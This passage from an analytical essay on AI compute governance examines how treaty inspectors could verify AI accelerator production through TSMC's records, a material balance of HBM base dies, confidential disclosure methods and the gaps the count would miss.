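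Al Ramiah and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. Their list of equipment to track includes machines for hybrid bonding and for making HBM and CoWoS packages, and they want the international body to update it regularly. It is less clear how their production registry would treat base dies, because it would define an AI chip by its performance on standard tests, and a standard base die does no arithmetic.

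None of the lists includes the companies that make optical engines, but this is a minor gap while most engines go into network equipment.

Scher and colleagues leave the exact list of monitored activities to an annex, so negotiators could close these gaps by adding base dies and bonding. Each addition would bring in more plants, though, which would weaken the case for monitoring because it rests on there being few of them.

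### More of the evidence at TSMC

*The Closing Window* (2026) calls the concentration of the chip supply chain "a governance asset", because new chips come from few sources and inspectors have fewer sites to monitor. By that reasoning, TSMC's expansion into more stages of production should make counting easier. For a future accelerator with NVHBM, TSMC could make the compute dies and base dies, bond the compute dies and do the final packaging. One agreement with TSMC would give inspectors most of the records, and the company could match those records for each product.

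The drawback is that inspectors would have fewer independent records to compare. When one company ships parts to another, both keep a record. If TSMC had left 100,000 H100s out of its 2023 total, SK hynix would have shipped about 500,000 more HBM stacks than the declared accelerators needed. If TSMC makes, bonds and packages the dies itself, no second company records the transfers between those stages, so TSMC's records for all three could be consistent with an incorrect total.

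Moving base dies to TSMC adds a check on memory makers, although TSMC's growing role also removes some of the checks on TSMC itself. For Micron's current HBM4, an inspector has to rely on Micron's own counts of both base dies and stacks. Once TSMC makes the base dies for Micron's HBM4E, the inspector can compare TSMC's shipments with Micron's receipts, which should match. SK hynix's HBM4 already allows this comparison, but Samsung's does not, because Samsung both supplies and receives the base dies.

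Inspectors could also test TSMC's figures by installing instruments on its machines, monitoring its purchases of materials and checking shipments as they leave the site. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) suggests these methods for any chip factory that might under-report its output. Purchase records would probably be too coarse to reveal a modest diversion, because TSMC uses the same blank wafers for phone chips. Instruments on a CoWoS or SoIC line would be more useful, since fewer other products pass through it.

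TSMC may also not know who will own an accelerator. Broadcom works with Google on its TPUs, and Marvell and Alchip help Amazon's Annapurna Labs with Trainium. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research group estimates demand for chip components, attributes the components to Google and Amazon rather than to these partners. An inspector would need the designers' records to make the same attribution reliably.

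Political access to TSMC is a separate problem. The draft treaty gives the leading role to the United States and China, but most of TSMC's plants are in Taiwan. Scher and colleagues propose that Taiwan declare itself bound by the treaty and open to inspections without signing it, as it does with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Without such an arrangement, TSMC, which has most of the evidence, would be outside the inspection system.

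### A material balance for base dies

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states declare how much nuclear material they have and where it is, and inspectors check the accounts. The same method suits base dies because every HBM4 stack has exactly one. Inspectors would calculate:

*unexplained base dies = good base dies made − dies in declared accelerators − scrap − growth in stock − dies in other products*

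Suppose that companies declare one million accelerators with eight stacks each. Eight is a realistic number. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer*, NVIDIA's B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM3E, which is eight stacks of 36 gigabytes. The declared accelerators contain eight million base dies. If the foundries report nine million good ones, this leaves:

*9,000,000 − 8 × 1,000,000 = 1,000,000*

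If all of these became working stacks, they could equip up to 125,000 undeclared accelerators with eight stacks each, or 62,500 with 16.

Ordinary scrap could account for the whole million. With the yields from the earlier HBM4 example (99% per bond in a 12-layer stack and 98% in final packaging), a million accelerators need about 9.2 million good base dies. Nine million would be too few, and inspectors would have to ask where the other stacks came from. If 99.5% of bonds succeed, the requirement falls to about 8.7 million, which leaves roughly 330,000 of the nine million base dies unexplained. Raising the yield per bond by half a percentage point therefore lowers the requirement by more than half a million dies, equivalent to about 68,000 accelerators.

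Inspectors would need actual counts of failed stacks, since an estimated yield is far too imprecise. With such counts, the balance might look like this:

| | Base dies |
|---|---|
| Good base dies from the foundries | 9,000,000 |
| In one million declared accelerators | −8,000,000 |
| In stacks that failed during assembly | −500,000 |
| In 12,500 packages that failed | −100,000 |
| Added to stock | −250,000 |
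| In other products, such as FPGAs and networking chips | −100,000 |
| Unexplained | 50,000 |

The remaining 50,000 dies are 0.6% of production but could equip 6,250 accelerators. Counting errors could easily be that large. The draft treaty requires monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, and 16 accelerators with eight stacks each use 128 base dies. A realistic balance could not detect a diversion that small, so it can only rule out large ones.

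It would also be hard to hide 125,000 diverted accelerators after production. At 2,000 watts each, they would use 250 megawatts, not counting cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts if nobody has tried to conceal them. The owner would have to spread the accelerators over more than 25 sites to stay below that size. The 6,250 accelerators in the table would need only two sites.

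Inspectors can easily check growth in stock if they can count the stacks in a warehouse, but parts still in production are harder to count. Suppose a base die takes three months to become part of a finished accelerator. If foundries raise output from 500,000 to one million base dies a month during the year, the number in production grows by 1.5 million, which is more than the million that the inspectors are trying to explain. They would need counts from every plant on the same day, or a balance that covers several years.

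Scrap is the easiest explanation to fake, because a memory maker could secretly sell working stacks and report them as failures. Scher and colleagues would treat broken AI chips as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction, and negotiators could apply the same rule to failed stacks. Baker suggests watching the destruction in person and with cameras, or making companies store discarded chips until they are obsolete.

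Inspectors would not have to examine every failed stack. Suppose that a memory maker reports 500,000 failures but has secretly sold 50,000 of those stacks. If inspectors ask to see 30 at random, the chance that at least one is missing is:

*1 − 0.9³⁰ = about 96%*

This works only if each stack has a serial number that the maker can't copy onto another broken stack.

Dies in other products are easier to trace because there are fewer of them. Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* estimates that NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of HBM by value in 2025. The rest went into products including FPGAs, networking chips and other companies' accelerators. If HBM4 followed the same pattern, up to 900,000 of the nine million base dies could go to customers other than these four. Inspectors would have to visit many smaller companies to confirm this.

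Separate balances for compute dies and interposers would help inspectors interpret a surplus of base dies. If TSMC had made 125,000 undeclared accelerators, it would have used extra compute dies and interposers as well as base dies. A surplus of base dies alone is more likely to come from scrap or stock, but HBM could also be going to a company whose compute dies come from an unmonitored foundry. Inspectors could not ignore this possibility, because HBM has reportedly reached China inside other packages.

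### Disclosure and commercial secrecy

The balance needs figures that companies normally keep from their competitors and often from their customers:

| Company | What it would have to disclose | What others could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry making base dies | Good base dies shipped, by design and memory maker | Each memory maker's planned output |
| Memory maker | Base dies received, stacks that passed and failed, stock, shipments by customer | Stacking yield and costs |
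| Bonding company | Dies received, bonded stacks that passed and failed | Yield of a new process |
| Packaging company | Compute dies and HBM stacks received, packages finished and scrapped | Timing and volume of new accelerators |
| Chip designer | Dies and stacks in each package, sales by customer | Unreleased designs and customers' plans |

The memory makers have the strongest commercial reason to object. Epoch AI estimates that HBM made up about two-thirds of the component cost of leading AI chips by the end of 2025. If NVIDIA learned that SK hynix's stacking yield had improved from 89% to 94%, it could demand a lower price. Samsung would also learn how its own yield compared. Governments may also object, because an inspector from a rival country could learn about manufacturing methods that export controls are supposed to protect.

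Baker replies that states have accepted similar intrusions before. Commercial secrecy was also an issue in negotiations over nuclear inspections, but nearly all states agreed to disclose the locations of their nuclear energy facilities. The United States and the Soviet Union even shared the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. Researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative similarly conclude that AI agreements resembling historical ones should be roughly as verifiable. But Baker acknowledges that governments currently care less about AI security than about nuclear weapons, so they will probably accept less intrusive inspections.

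Better methods could reduce how much companies need to reveal. Shavit proposes that a company first hand over only a hash of its AI training records, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. The company later reveals the records inside a computer system that both sides trust, and inspectors see only whether the records pass a test. Companies could do the same with production records by submitting a hash each month and revealing a few entries that inspectors choose later.

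The chip industry has its own reasons to develop such records. *Silicon Provenance*, by the industry association SEMI, recommends hashes, digital signatures and independent audits to trace chips from wafer to finished device and keep out counterfeits. A hash proves that a record hasn't changed since it was submitted, but the record could have been false from the start, so inspectors would still have to count some dies and stacks themselves.

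*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) suggests neutral organisations to verify production and ways to share data confidentially. Such an organisation could collect the figures in the balance and publish only the last line. Outsiders would learn that 50,000 base dies were unexplained but not how many stacks each memory maker had lost. Publishing combined totals for all three memory makers would be riskier, because each could subtract its own figures and learn the total for the other two.

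Sampling also limits how much information has to be disclosed. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that auditors trace a random sample of exported chips through contracts, shipping documents and delivery records, because tracing every chip isn't feasible. If 1% of a million declared accelerators had gone missing, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But the sample comes from documented exports, so it can't include accelerators that a manufacturer never declared. Only a material balance or a search for hidden data centres could find those.

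The replies are better developed on confidentiality than on why companies would take part. Koopmanschap and Barten leave legal and commercial obstacles out of their analysis, and acknowledge that these may become a problem before the technical limits do. A government could pass a law requiring disclosure, but the balance would need such laws in at least Taiwan, South Korea and the United States.

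### Accelerators the balance would miss

An HBM count misses accelerators that use no HBM. TechInsights' *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) describes one, the Groq 3 LPU, which NVIDIA has already added to its Vera Rubin platform. Groq's current chip has only 500 megabytes of built-in memory, so it would take 576 of them to hold as much data as the HBM of a single B300. A large hidden system built from such chips would therefore need a great many processor dies.

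Counting those dies would be much less informative than counting HBM. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers used only about 12% of advanced logic dies in 2025. Groq's dies are large enough to stand out, but smaller ones might not be.

Other accelerators use more ordinary memory. Qualcomm's planned AI250, for example, uses stacked phone memory. Powerful gaming cards can also run AI models. Shavit excludes these cards to protect individual owners' privacy, and because the slower links between them make them inefficient for the largest training runs. The exclusion becomes riskier if developers learn to train models over slower links.

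Existing accelerators are a larger gap, because a count of HBM4 base dies starts in 2026 and leaves out older chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates that companies have produced 20.2 million leading AI chips, of which researchers have traced 15.7 million to an owner. The estimates attribute another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners, and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million chips may remain unaccounted for after further work to trace them. That is eight times the largest diversion in the example above, although many of these chips are less powerful than accelerators with HBM4.

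Scher and colleagues propose looking for existing chips through mandatory declarations, several years of sales records, inspections and payments to owners who hand over their chips. Inspectors from other countries could check only a sample of the sales records, to limit how much commercial information is exposed. Loose HBM stacks made before monitoring began would need a similar search, since a company could later attach them to new processors.

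The balance also depends on every important manufacturer taking part. If SMIC made the compute dies and CXMT made the memory, accelerators could leave a Chinese packaging plant without affecting the accounts of TSMC, SK hynix, Samsung or Micron. Scher and colleagues mention China's growing domestic supply chain but still consider production monitoring feasible, which makes sense because their treaty would have China as a founding member. Under an agreement without China, the count would include Chinese companies' accelerators only if they came from abroad.

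Even a participating country might have a secret plant. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could currently build a hidden factory for leading AI chips, because it would be too large and complex. A line that bonds older logic to ordinary DRAM would probably be easier to hide, especially in a factory that already makes camera sensors or flash memory.

Baker found no case in which a country had tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under the standard inspection system, but the same system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities. In three of the four countries where inspectors investigated such facilities, they acted mainly on tips from intelligence agencies. Similar leads to undeclared accelerator production could come from purchases of bonding machines or deliveries of DRAM wafers to a logic factory.
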